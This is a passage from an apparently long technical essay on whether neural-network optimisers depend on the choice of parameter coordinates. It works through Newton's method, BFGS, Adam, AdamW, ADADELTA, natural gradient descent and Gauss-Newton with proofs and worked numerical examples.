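Kristiadi and colleagues use this to explain why Newton's method is only affine-equivariant in practice. The coefficients get lost in the same way as the identity matrix in gradient descent, because they are zero in the original coordinates and automatic differentiation does not add them when the coordinates change.

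A finite step needs a further correction, since a path that is straight according to the connection looks curved in most charts. Zhou, Yano and Sugiyama (2025), in *Dual Riemannian Newton Method on Statistical Manifolds*, build a Newton method for statistical models that uses the connection twice, once in the Hessian and once to bend the step. If β is the Newton direction, their update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + βᵢ − ½ Σⱼₖ Γⁱⱼₖ βⱼβₖ

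In the running example, adding a tenth of the Newton direction in the chart θ moves the output from 2 to 1.8. In log θ, this scaled direction is −0.1, and adding it without the correction gives an output of about 1.8097. The correction subtracts a further 0.005 from log θ, which brings the output to about 1.8006. This is closer to 1.8 but still not exact, because the formula follows the curved path only to second order.

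### The connection has to come from somewhere

The two engineers who disagreed about the metric can also disagree about the connection. If the one who started with log θ sets the connection coefficient to zero in that chart, the coefficient in θ is −1/θ, which is −0.5 at the current point. The covariant Hessian in θ is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the Newton step is −1 in θ, whichever chart is used to compute it. The other engineer, who sets the coefficient to zero in θ, gets a step of −2, again regardless of the chart.

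Setting the connection coefficients to zero in one chosen chart still leaves the method dependent on that chart. The result is ordinary Newton's method in that chart, and using it in another chart requires keeping track of the original one. As *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes, the covariant Hessian of a fixed loss depends on the choice of connection, and a connection does not require a metric.

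A metric, though, determines a particular connection, called the Levi-Civita connection, whose coefficients are computed from the metric and its first derivatives. Suppose that in the running example we measure the length of a move by how far the output moves. This metric is 1 everywhere in the chart θ and θ² in the chart log θ. Its Levi-Civita coefficients are 0 and 1, so both engineers would compute a step of −2 without having to agree on whose chart came first. We still have to choose a metric instead of a connection, but this is progress if the metric comes from the network's outputs.

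Even then, coordinate independence alone does not determine a single Newton method, because Levi-Civita is not the only possible connection. For a family of probability distributions, Zhou and colleagues consider a range of connections, indexed by a number α, which one can calculate from the distributions. The Levi-Civita connection is the case α = 0. The choice of α can affect speed. Their method converges quadratically near a suitable minimum, but for certain losses α = 1/3 or −1/3 gives cubic convergence.

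A metric on N parameters has N(N + 1)/2 separate entries at each point, and a symmetric connection has N times as many, or about 500 million for a network of only 1000 parameters. Zhou and colleagues avoid computing these entries individually, because the algorithm uses only certain sums. Solving for the Newton direction still takes on the order of N³ operations, as in the ordinary method.

### Singular and indefinite Hessians

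All of this assumes that the Hessian has an inverse. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that Newton's method cannot work where the Hessian is singular. An almost singular Hessian is also a problem, because dividing by a small curvature gives a huge step. Grosse gives the example of a confidently wrong classifier, whose loss is nearly linear in the output score z, with slope about −1 and curvature about exp(z). At z = −10, the Newton step is about 22,000.

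When the Hessian is invertible but indefinite, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and Newton's method can move towards a saddle point instead of a minimum. For example, the loss (θ₁² − θ₂²)/2 has a saddle point at the origin. Newton's method jumps there in one step from any starting point, while gradient descent moves away from it along θ₂. Equivariance doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that the method goes to the same point in every affine chart.

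Affine changes of coordinates preserve the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of the Hessian, but nonlinear changes can alter them. With the target at 1, the second derivative in the chart θ is 1 everywhere, and Newton's method reaches the target in one step. In log θ the second derivative is θ(2θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.5 and negative below that, so the problem is no longer convex. From θ = 0.25, the step in log θ is −1.5, so the output falls to about 0.06, further from the target. A connection removes this dependence on the chart, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the covariant Hessian can itself be singular or indefinite away from a minimum.

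For networks with squared-error loss, *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) splits the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss-Newton part uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs and is never negative in any direction. The other part multiplies the prediction errors by second derivatives of the outputs, and it contains all the non-convexity and the whole extra term. In the running example with target 0, the Hessian of 8 in log θ is the sum of a Gauss-Newton part of 4, which gives the right step, and an error part of 4. The Gauss-Newton method keeps only the Gauss-Newton part.

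The usual fix for a Hessian that isn't positive definite is damping, which replaces H by H + λI for some positive number λ. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies damped versions of Gauss-Newton and Newton's method. Damping always makes the Gauss-Newton matrix positive definite. For Newton's method, the guarantee requires an additional condition and holds only with high probability over a fixed number of steps. Damping also reintroduces the identity matrix, which makes the step depend on the coordinates again. With λ = 1 in the running example, the Newton step is −1 in the chart θ, but the step computed in the chart 10θ converts to about −0.02 in θ.

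### BFGS needs the right starting matrix

Quasi-Newton methods avoid second derivatives by estimating the curvature from successive gradients. The best known is BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It keeps an estimate W of the inverse Hessian and steps along −Wp. If s is the latest move and y is the resulting change in the gradient, the new estimate is

W_new = (I − syᵀ/yᵀs) W (I − ysᵀ/yᵀs) + ssᵀ/yᵀs

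Both *Explicit Global Convergence Rates of BFGS without Line Search* (2025) and *Affine-Invariant Global Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of BFGS under Self-Concordance* (2025) present the affine invariance of BFGS as a known result. The proof is by induction. Under θ̄ = Aθ + c, the move s becomes As and the change in gradient y becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀy, so yᵀs stays the same. If the current estimate W has transformed as W̄ = AWAᵀ, substituting these into the BFGS formula shows that the next estimate transforms the same way.

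The induction requires the base case W̄₀ = AW₀Aᵀ. *A Bregman Extension of quasi-Newton updates I* (2010) transforms the starting matrix this way in its proof of invariance for a broader family of updates. Starting BFGS from the identity matrix in every chart violates this condition unless AAᵀ = I, and it makes the first step plain gradient descent. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* similarly warns that its own algorithms lose their invariance if a running estimate of the metric starts from the identity.

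In the running example with η = 1, BFGS started from W₀ = 1 takes the output from 2 to 0 in one step in the chart θ. In the chart 10θ, starting from W̄₀ = 1, the first step only takes the output to 1.98. BFGS then correctly estimates the inverse curvature as 100, and the second step reaches 0. Starting from W̄₀ = 100 would have given the same run as in θ.

Castera and Ochs avoid part of the problem by starting from a multiple of the identity, calculated from an initial move and the resulting change in the gradient. Multiplying every parameter by c multiplies this starting matrix by c², as it does the inverse Hessian, so the method is invariant under uniform rescaling as well as rotations. It isn't invariant under a separate rescaling of each parameter, because the correctly transformed starting matrix would have different entries along its diagonal.

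## Proof for Adam: only reordering, sign flips and shifts are respected

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam in 2015, and it has become the default optimiser for transformers and many other networks. Like BFGS, it uses past gradients to rescale the current one, but it stores only one scale per parameter, while BFGS stores a whole matrix. Adam's equivariance group is smaller than gradient descent's and contains only reorderings, sign flips and shifts of the parameters.

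### Adam's update

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the derivative and a running average v of the squared derivative. Both start at zero. If pₖ is the gradient at the start of step k, the step is

mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)pₖ

vₖ = β₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)pₖ²

m̂ₖ = mₖ/(1 − β₁ᵏ),  v̂ₖ = vₖ/(1 − β₂ᵏ)

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − η m̂ₖ/(√v̂ₖ + ε)

All of these operations, including the squaring and the division, act on each parameter separately. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The third line is the bias correction, which is needed because the averages start at zero and so are too small at first.

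In the running example, the first derivative is 2, so m₁ = 0.2 and v₁ = 0.004. Bias correction turns these into 2 and 4, and the update is −η · 2/√4 = −η, ignoring the tiny ε. For any first derivative p, the update is −ηp/(|p| + ε), which is −η times the sign of p, apart from the effect of ε.

Later steps approach the same form when the learning rate is small. The parameters then barely move over the period that the averages cover, so m̂ and v̂ settle near p and p². Jackson (2023), in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*, gives this argument for large batches, in which the gradient has little noise. If we neglect ε, the flow is

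dθ/dt = −sign(p)

With small batches, noise raises v̂ above m̂², and the steps become shorter than η.

### The scale of the loss and the scale of a parameter

Adam is invariant to rescaling the gradient, but a gradient can change scale for two reasons, and only one of them should leave the update unchanged.

Suppose first that we multiply the loss by a positive constant c. This multiplies every derivative by c, and therefore m̂ and √v̂ too, so their ratio stays the same. This is desirable because the units of the loss shouldn't affect where the parameters go. As Lin, Dangel and colleagues point out in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?* (2024), users of Adam need not worry whether their code sums the loss over the data or averages it. When ε is positive the invariance is only approximate, but the approximation is close unless the gradients are tiny.

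It also has a drawback, which Jackson describes. If the true gradient is zero and only noise remains, a larger batch reduces the noise and so shrinks the steps of gradient descent. Adam's steps stay about the same size because v̂ falls along with the noise, and they shrink only once the noise is so small that ε dominates the denominator.

Now suppose that we rescale a parameter instead, θ̄ = cθ. The derivative shrinks by a factor of c, and Adam's update again stays the same. But the same move is c times as long in the new coordinate, so an equivariant algorithm would have to multiply its update by c. According to Goodbrake, this is why Adam is not equivariant even under changes of scale.

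| At θ = 2 | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Adam's rate in the chart | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Converted to a rate for θ | −1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Converted, with the loss doubled | −1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Time for the output to fall from 2 to 0.02 | 1.98 | 19.8 | 4.6 |

Adam is still less sensitive to scale than gradient descent. Switching from θ to the chart 10θ made gradient descent 100 times slower, but Adam only 10 times slower. In Grosse's regression, switching from minutes to seconds multiplies Adam's effective learning rate by 60, compared with 3600 for gradient descent.

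If we scale every parameter by c, multiplying η by c and dividing ε by c recovers the original run exactly. Castera and Ochs accordingly list Adam's response to geometric scaling as dependent on its settings, and its invariance to the scale of the loss as unconditional. As with gradient descent, a single learning rate can't compensate when only some parameters change scale. In the earlier example, with loss (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2, storing 10θ₁ instead of θ₁ changes the velocity of Adam's flow at (2, 2) from (−1, −1) to (−0.1, −1).

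Jackson thinks Adam succeeds because its steps have a fixed size. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. When W₁ grows, the gradient for W₂ grows too, so gradient descent takes larger steps in W₂, which in turn enlarge the gradient for W₁. In a test problem whose gradients are pure noise, Jackson finds that this feedback makes the weights grow exponentially whatever the learning rate. Adam avoids the feedback because the size of its steps in W₂ does not depend on the size of W₁.

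This is a good argument for Adam over gradient descent, but Adam is not fully equivariant. Suppose we double W₁ and halve W₂, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Relative to the size of W₂, a gradient descent step in W₂ is now four times as large as before, and an Adam step is twice as large. An equivariant algorithm would halve the step, so its relative size would stay the same.

### The proof

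Reorderings, sign flips and shifts make up the maps g(θ) = Pθ + c, where c is a constant vector and P is a signed permutation matrix. Each row and column of P has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. Adam respects all of these maps exactly, at any step size. A shift doesn't change the derivatives, and P reorders them and flips some of their signs. P changes m in the same way, but v is only reordered because squaring removes the signs. By induction, the two runs match at every step.

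Adam's first step is enough to show that Adam respects no other reparameterisations. Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations*, prove this for orthogonal maps, with a positive ε and any learning rate. A short preliminary argument extends their result to every smooth reparameterisation.

Write F(p) for the vector with entries pᵢ/(|pᵢ| + ε), so that the first update is −ηF(p). Equivariance requires

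g(θ − ηF(p)) = g(θ) − ηF((A⁻¹)ᵀp)

for every gradient p, where A is the Jacobian of g at θ. Take p so small that all derivatives are far below ε. Then F(p) is approximately p/ε, and Adam's first step is gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε. Comparing the two sides to first order in p gives A = (A⁻¹)ᵀ, or AAᵀ = I. This holds at every θ, so by the result for gradient descent, g must be a rigid motion, g(θ) = Qθ + c with Q orthogonal.

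From here we can follow Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls. For a rigid motion the new gradient is Qp, and the condition simplifies to

QF(p) = F(Qp)

Choose a linear loss whose gradient is s in the j-th parameter and zero in all others, and let s go to infinity. On the left, F(p) approaches the j-th unit vector, so QF(p) approaches the j-th column of Q. On the right, F(Qp) approaches the signs of the entries in that column. Every entry of the column must therefore equal its own sign, so it is 0, 1 or −1. The columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, so exactly one entry is nonzero. This is true for every j, and the columns are perpendicular, so their nonzero entries lie in different rows and Q is a signed permutation.

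The preliminary argument needs a positive ε. If ε is zero, we can use the flow instead, which requires A sign(p) = sign((A⁻¹)ᵀp). Setting p to each unit vector in turn shows that every entry of A is 0, 1 or −1. If we then give p the same signs as a row of A, the corresponding entry on the left is the number of nonzero entries in that row. The entry on the right is at most 1, so each row has at most one nonzero entry. The Jacobian is therefore a signed permutation at every point, and because the map is smooth, the Jacobian can't jump from one signed permutation to another, so it is constant.

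Goodbrake also derives this group from the flow, and notes that signed permutations are the symmetries of a cube in N dimensions. Adam's first step suggests where the cube comes from. If ε is negligible and no derivative is zero, every parameter moves up or down by η, so the step ends at a corner of a cube centred on the starting point. Gradient descent has no such preferred directions. With a single parameter, Adam and gradient descent have the same group.

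Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls also checked the result numerically. They described piecewise-linear functions on a grid either by their values at the grid points or by the coefficients of a cosine transform, which is an orthogonal change of coordinates. Gradient descent runs in the two descriptions agreed to about 14 decimal places. For a linear loss, Adam's first steps differed by 0.02 with 8 parameters and by 0.13 with 128. These differences give no reason to prefer either description.

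### Squares do not survive a rotation

We can't make Adam respect rotations by rotating its memory along with the parameters. The average m rotates like a gradient, but v is built from squared gradient entries, which don't determine what the squares will be after a rotation. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squared entries (1, 1). After a rotation by 45°, the gradients become (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and their squared entries are (0, 2) and (2, 0).

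Adam does not store the product p₁p₂, which is needed to compute the rotated squares. An algorithm that averages the whole matrix ppᵀ would retain this product, but the matrix has N² entries for N parameters.

Transformers have a symmetry of this kind. Jackson notes that one can rotate the vectors passed between layers and adjust the surrounding weight matrices so that every output stays the same. The original and rotated networks remain equivalent under gradient descent if they see the same data in the same order, but generally not under Adam. Since the two networks compute the same function at the start, Jackson regards the difference between their later paths as noise and suggests that removing it could improve training.

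### Weight decay removes the shifts

Engineers usually train large networks with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − η m̂ₖ/(√v̂ₖ + ε) − ηλθₖ₋₁

Here λ is a small positive constant. The last term depends on where zero is. In the running example, with θ = 2 and ηλ = 0.01, weight decay changes θ by −0.02. If we store θ + 10 instead, the stored value is 12 and weight decay changes it by −0.12. Reorderings and sign flips leave zero in place, so AdamW respects them, but it doesn't respect shifts.

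Adam would still respect shifts if the penalty were part of the loss. Adding λθ²/2 to the loss and rewriting it in terms of θ̄ = θ + 10 gives λ(θ̄ − 10)²/2, which pulls towards the same network. AdamW applies its decay outside the loss, so the decay is not rewritten and pulls θ̄ towards 0 instead of 10. With decay, correcting for a uniform rescaling by c also requires dividing λ by c when multiplying η by c.

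### What the square root does

Without the square root, the update would be −ηm̂/v̂, and the flow would be

dθ/dt = −1/p

for each parameter. When θ̄ = cθ, the derivative shrinks by a factor of c and this rate grows by a factor of c, as it should. Goodbrake observes that Adam would then respect reparameterisations of each parameter on its own. These include nonlinear ones such as log θ, at least in the limit of small steps, where all the derivatives in the averages come from nearly the same point.

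| At θ = 2, without the square root | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the chart | −0.5 | −5 | −0.25 |
| Converted to a rate for θ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Converted, with the loss doubled | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The last row shows that without the root, doubling the loss halves the speed. Dividing one average by another can't give both kinds of invariance, with or without the root. With the root, the update doesn't depend on the gradient's scale at all, but it must depend on that scale to behave correctly when the parameters are rescaled.

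Adam and AdaGrad, an earlier method that sums squared gradients instead of averaging them, differ from natural gradient descent in a square root. This square root determines whether a method respects rescalings of individual parameters, so it matters for coordinate changes. *Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) treats both methods as relaxed forms of natural gradient descent and describes the square root as "only a slight difference".

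Lin and colleagues remove the root and try to recover invariance to the scale of the loss in another way. If the loss is an average over B examples, its gradient is 1/B times that of the summed loss, and the squared gradient is 1/B² times as large. A second derivative would shrink only by a factor of B, so they multiply the squared gradient by B. They justify this on the grounds that the summed loss is minus the log-probability that the model gives to all the labels in the batch. Probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the loss. The correction works because the formula includes B. If someone doubles the loss without adjusting the formula, the steps still change.

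They also prove that a version with the full matrix ppᵀ is equivariant under every invertible linear map, like Newton's method, whereas the version with one scale per parameter is equivariant only under separate rescalings of the parameters. As with BFGS, the proof assumes that the starting matrix transforms correctly. In practice, Lin and colleagues start the average at 1 in every coordinate system, so the invariance is inexact until the starting value has negligible weight in the average.

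An older reason for the root is stability near a minimum, where the gradient goes to zero and 1/p becomes huge. In the running example, suppose θ = 0.1, η = 0.1 and the averages equal their current values. The next step lands on the minimum at 0 with the root, but without it the step is −1 and the output overshoots to −0.9. Lin and colleagues reply that averaging over past gradients and adding a damping constant can keep the denominator from becoming too small, though a fixed constant makes the update depend on the coordinates again.

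The experiments removed the root from RMSProp, a predecessor of Adam that lacks the average m, and used modern learning-rate schedules and a random search over settings. On two convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-100 images, the root-free method closed the gap in test error between adaptive methods and stochastic gradient descent. On vision transformers, it did about as well as methods with the root. The root did help in older-style training with a constant learning rate, an average that starts at zero and no correction for batch size.

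In *Remove that Square Root*, Choudhury, Tupitsa and colleagues (2024) propose KATE, a variant of AdaGrad without the square root. They prove that KATE is scale-invariant for generalised linear models, whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. They also prove that, for smooth non-convex losses, it converges at a rate proportional to log T/√T after T steps, which matches the best known rates for AdaGrad and Adam.

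These results make it hard to argue that adaptive methods need the square root. They are weaker evidence that respecting rescalings is useful, because Lin and colleagues trained each network in its usual coordinates. They also suggest another reason why convolutional networks improved, which is that removing the root stops the method from behaving like sign descent.

### ADADELTA's correction of units

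*ADADELTA* tried to repair the units in 2012 while keeping the root. Dividing a gradient by the root of an average squared gradient, as AdaGrad does and Adam later did, gives a number without units. The paper took the missing factor from Newton's method, where, with one parameter, the inverse of the second derivative has the size of an update divided by a derivative. ADADELTA estimates this ratio from the typical sizes of recent updates and recent derivatives:

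Δθₖ = −(RMS[Δθ]ₖ₋₁ / RMS[p]ₖ) pₖ

RMS[x] stands for the square root of a running average of x² plus a small constant ε. The rule has no learning rate. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't affect the ratio of pₖ to RMS[p]ₖ. If all past updates are c times as large in a new coordinate, so is the next one. The rule therefore seems to have both kinds of invariance.

The flaw is in the first step, where there are no past updates and RMS[Δθ]₀ is therefore √ε in every chart. With the paper's settings of ε = 10⁻⁶ and a decay rate of 0.95, the first update in the running example is about −0.0045 in θ, 10θ and log θ, which is the same failure as Adam's.

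This dependence on ε persists, because for a given sequence of derivatives, every later update is also proportional to √ε if we neglect the ε in the denominator. Matching a run in θ with one in 10θ would require ε to be 100 times larger in the numerator and 100 times smaller in the denominator. The single constant ε can't have the right units in both places, because it is added to a squared update in the numerator and to a squared derivative in the denominator.

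The choice of ε mattered little in the paper's test, which trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With ε between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² and three different decay rates, the test error after six passes through the data stayed between 1.83% and 2.59%. For stochastic gradient descent, it ranged from 2.26% to 58.10% as the learning rate fell from 1 to 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the effect on the denominator, changing ε by a factor of a million is equivalent to rescaling every parameter by a factor of 1000, so large changes of scale seem to have had little effect on this network's test error. Over 50 passes, however, gradient descent with momentum and a well-chosen learning rate reached a lower test error than ADADELTA.

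## Why natural gradient descent and Gauss-Newton do not depend on coordinates

Gradient descent and Adam compute their updates from gradients alone, and both depend on the choice of coordinates. If a network has two or more parameters, no rule that computes a nonzero update from a single gradient gives equivalent updates under every invertible linear change of coordinates. Natural gradient descent and the Gauss-Newton method avoid this limitation by also using the network's outputs, which are the same in all coordinates.

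### Why one gradient is not enough

Suppose a network has parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and its loss is L = θ₁. The gradient is (1, 0), so gradient descent lowers θ₁ and holds θ₂ fixed. If we store the sum θ₁ + θ₂ instead of θ₂, the loss still equals the first coordinate and the gradient is still (1, 0), but gradient descent now lowers θ₁ while holding the sum fixed, so θ₂ rises. The gradient determines how closely the contours of the loss are spaced, but the direction in which gradient descent crosses them depends on the coordinates.

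To turn this into a proof, let V(p) be the update that a rule produces from the gradient p. The rule respects an invertible linear map A if

V((A⁻¹)ᵀp) = A V(p)

Any nonzero gradient becomes (1, 0, …, 0) in suitable linear coordinates. An update that is zero in one coordinate system is zero in all of them, so it is enough to consider the gradient p = (1, 0, …, 0). Let the update be (v₁, …, v_N).

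1. Double every parameter except the first. The gradient stays the same because its other entries are zero, so the rule must return the same numbers. But the change of coordinates doubles v₂, …, v_N, so these must be zero.
2. Now apply a shear that replaces θ₂ by θ₁ + θ₂. The gradient again stays the same, but the update (v₁, 0, 0, …) becomes (v₁, v₁, 0, …). So v₁ must be zero too.

If the gradient is zero, the update must be zero too, because doubling every parameter would double the update but leave the gradient at zero. The proof doesn't assume that V is linear or even continuous, so it covers rules that clip the gradient, normalise it or take its signs. Letting the rule depend on the parameter values would not help either, because shifting the parameters can give them any values without changing the gradient.

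With a single parameter there are no shears, and one family of rules remains invariant. Under θ̄ = cθ the condition is V(p/c) = cV(p). Setting c = p gives V(1) = pV(p), so V(p) = k/p for a constant k. With k = −1, this is the flow of Adam without its square root. It moves fastest where the loss is flattest, which is rarely desirable.

An algorithm therefore needs more information than a single gradient provides. Newton's method adds the Hessian, and BFGS compares successive gradients. Natural gradient descent adds a matrix that measures how much the network's predictions change when its parameters change.

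### The Fisher matrix and Amari's update

Suppose that the network gives each possible output y a probability P(y | x, θ), which depends on the input x. Write sᵢ = ∂ log P/∂θᵢ for the rate at which the log-probability of y changes with parameter i. The Fisher information matrix is

Fᵢⱼ = E[sᵢsⱼ]

The average runs over inputs, usually those in the training data, and over outputs y drawn from the network's own predictions, not over the training labels. Amari's 1998 update multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix:

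Δθ = −η F⁻¹p

In the running example, we can treat the output θ as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Up to a constant, the negative log-probability of y is (y − θ)²/2, which equals the loss θ²/2 at the target y = 0. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is s = y − θ. F is the average of s², which equals the variance, so F = 1. In the chart 10θ, the derivative is a tenth as large, so F = 0.01. In the chart log θ, it is θ times as large, so F = θ².

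| At θ = 2 | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Fisher matrix | 1 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Natural gradient rate in the chart | −2 | −20 | −1 |
| Converted to a rate for θ | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The output follows dθ/dt = −θ in every chart and falls from 2 to 0.02 in a time of about 4.6. We also got the values 0.01 and 4 when we carried the identity metric over from the chart θ, but here they come from the network's predictions.

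### Steepest descent per unit of KL divergence

The Fisher matrix comes from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of log P − log Q over outputs drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and its definition does not involve parameters.

Let d be a small update, and expand the divergence between the predictions at θ and at θ + d:

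KL = −E[s]ᵀd − ½ dᵀE[∇² log P]d + …

Here ∇² log P is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. The probabilities add up to 1 for every θ. Differentiating this fact once gives E[s] = 0, so the first term vanishes. Differentiating it again gives E[∇² log P] = −E[ssᵀ] = −F. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

Martens (2014) notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the KL divergence has the same second-order term when the two distributions are swapped, so its asymmetry doesn't matter for small updates.

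Now look for the update that lowers the loss most for a fixed small divergence. To first order, the loss changes by pᵀd, so we minimise pᵀd while holding ½dᵀFd constant. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the condition is p + λFd = 0, so

d = −(1/λ) F⁻¹p

This is Amari's update with η = 1/λ. If we had held the ordinary length |d| constant instead, the same calculation would have given gradient descent.

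The direction doesn't depend on coordinates because neither the change in the loss nor the divergence used to derive it does. The derivation is a less convincing reason to expect fast training. Martens points out that it gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should reduce the loss more than a gradient step of well-chosen size, and prefers to think of F as an approximation to the Hessian.

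### The proof, index by index

The derivatives of the log-probability transform in the same way as the derivatives of the loss, so sⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼs̄ᵢ. The Jacobian A depends on neither x nor y, so we can take it outside the average:

Fⱼₖ = E[sⱼsₖ] = Σᵢₗ Aᵢⱼ E[s̄ᵢs̄ₗ] Aₗₖ = Σᵢₗ Aᵢⱼ F̄ᵢₗ Aₗₖ

This is F = AᵀF̄A, the transformation law of a metric. There is no extra term of the kind that spoils Newton's method, because the Fisher matrix contains only products of first derivatives. Write Fʲᵏ, with raised indices, for the entries of the inverse matrix. Inverting the law gives

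F̄ⁱˡ = Σⱼₖ Aᵢⱼ Fʲᵏ Aₗₖ

Goodbrake then carries the flow dθⱼ/dt = −Σₖ Fʲᵏpₖ over to the new coordinates:

dθ̄ᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ dθⱼ/dt

= −Σⱼₖ Aᵢⱼ Fʲᵏ pₖ

= −Σⱼₖₗ Aᵢⱼ Fʲᵏ Aₗₖ p̄ₗ

= −Σₗ F̄ⁱˡ p̄ₗ

The first line uses the law for velocities, the third uses pₖ = Σₗ Aₗₖp̄ₗ, and the last uses the law for the inverse. Computing the Fisher matrix and the gradient in the new coordinates from the start gives the same flow. The proof works for every smooth reparameterisation as long as F has an inverse. With finite steps, the invariance is exact only for affine changes of coordinates.

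The Fisher matrix is not enough to make momentum independent of coordinates. Goodbrake proposes an accelerated version of natural gradient descent,

θ″ = −(r/t)θ′ − F⁻¹p

with a constant r, and describes it as natural. The last term does transform correctly, but the acceleration on the left still picks up the extra term D²g(θ′, θ′), which is zero for all velocities only if g is affine. The equivariance group of this equation is therefore the same as that of Newton's method. To remove the extra term, one would have to add the Levi-Civita coefficients of the Fisher metric to the acceleration.

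### A coin in two charts

In the running example, the Fisher matrix is constant in the chart θ, which makes this chart look special. A model of a biased coin predicts heads with probability u, and an engineer would usually store either u or the log-odds w = log(u/(1 − u)), which the last layer of a two-class classifier usually computes. The Fisher matrix is not constant in either of these charts.

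Suppose that 60% of the tosses in the data are heads and that the model currently predicts u = 0.1. The loss is the average of minus the log-probability:

L = −0.6 log u − 0.4 log(1 − u)

The derivative of the loss is (u − 0.6)/(u(1 − u)) with respect to u and u − 0.6 with respect to w. The Fisher matrix is 1/(u(1 − u)) in the u coordinate and u(1 − u) in the w coordinate.

| At u = 0.1 | Chart u | Chart w |
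|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| Derivative of the loss | −5.56 | −0.5 |
| Fisher matrix | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| Gradient flow, converted to a rate for u | 5.56 | 0.045 |
| Natural gradient rate in the chart | 0.5 | 5.56 |
| Natural gradient, converted to a rate for u | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient flow changes the prediction u 123 times faster in one chart than in the other. The natural gradient gives du/dt = 0.6 − u in both charts, so u approaches the observed frequency, 0.6, exponentially.

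The Fisher matrix in the chart u is about 101 at u = 0.01 and 4 at u = 0.5, so the same small change in u is about five times as long near 0.01 as near 0.5. This fits the idea of measuring changes by their effect on predictions, because a change from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of heads and is much easier to detect in data than a change from 50% to 51%.

### Gauss-Newton pulls back a metric from the outputs

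The Fisher matrix belongs to a larger family of matrices that all transform correctly. Let z be the network's vector of outputs on an input x, and let J be its Jacobian with respect to the parameters. Choose a positive definite matrix M to measure changes in the outputs. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of JᵀMJ over the data:

G = E[JᵀMJ]

A small update Δθ changes the outputs by JΔθ, so

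ΔθᵀGΔθ = E[(JΔθ)ᵀM(JΔθ)]

The length of an update is the length of the change it causes in the outputs. Geometers call G the pullback of M. The chain rule gives J = J̄A, so G = AᵀḠA. The rest of the proof is the same as for the Fisher matrix. Martens shows that the result still holds when M depends on the input, the label and the current state of the network.

The Fisher matrix is also a pullback. By the chain rule, s is Jᵀ times the derivative of log P with respect to the outputs, so M is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution. The usual Gauss-Newton method instead uses the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs as M. In the running example, both choices give M = 1, so Gauss-Newton also moves θ at a rate of −2 in all three charts.

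When do the two choices agree? Assume that the loss is minus the log-probability of the label. Both matrices then contain second derivatives of minus the log-probability, but the Fisher matrix averages them over labels drawn from the network's predictions, whereas Gauss-Newton evaluates them at the training label. They are equal if the second derivatives don't depend on the label. Martens shows that this is the case when the log-probability has the form

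log P(y | z) = zᵀT(y) − log Z(z)

where T is any function of the label and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such distributions form an exponential family, and z is its natural parameter. The two most common losses fit this description: squared error, if z is the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, and cross-entropy, if z contains the scores that enter the softmax function.

The Gauss-Newton update depends on what we count as the model's output. If the coin model's output is the log-odds, M is u(1 − u), the same as the Fisher matrix, and Gauss-Newton changes u at a rate of 0.5. If the output is the probability u, M is 0.6/u² + 0.4/(1 − u)² ≈ 60.5, compared with a Fisher matrix of 11.1, and the rate falls to 0.092. Each rate is the same whether the engineer stores u or w as the parameter, so Gauss-Newton depends on the coordinates of the outputs but not on those of the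 parameters. The natural gradient does not depend on either set of coordinates.

For some choices of output, the second derivatives don't define a metric. In an example from Martens, a network predicts the mean and the log-variance of a normal distribution. If both are 0 and the label is 2, the matrix of second derivatives has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), which has a negative eigenvalue. The Fisher matrix at the same point has 1 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

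Many engineers compute the Fisher matrix with the training labels instead of outputs drawn from the network's predictions, because they then need only the gradients on individual examples. This empirical Fisher matrix also transforms correctly. In the running example it is the square of the only gradient, p², so the flow is −p/p² = −1/p, which is one of the natural rules for a single parameter. Martens uses this example as a warning. With the true Fisher matrix and any fixed learning rate η between 0 and 2, each step in the chart θ multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − η|, so the iteration converges, but with the empirical Fisher matrix it fails to converge to the minimum. Both flows are natural, so an optimiser needs other properties besides naturalness.

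### What happens to the outputs

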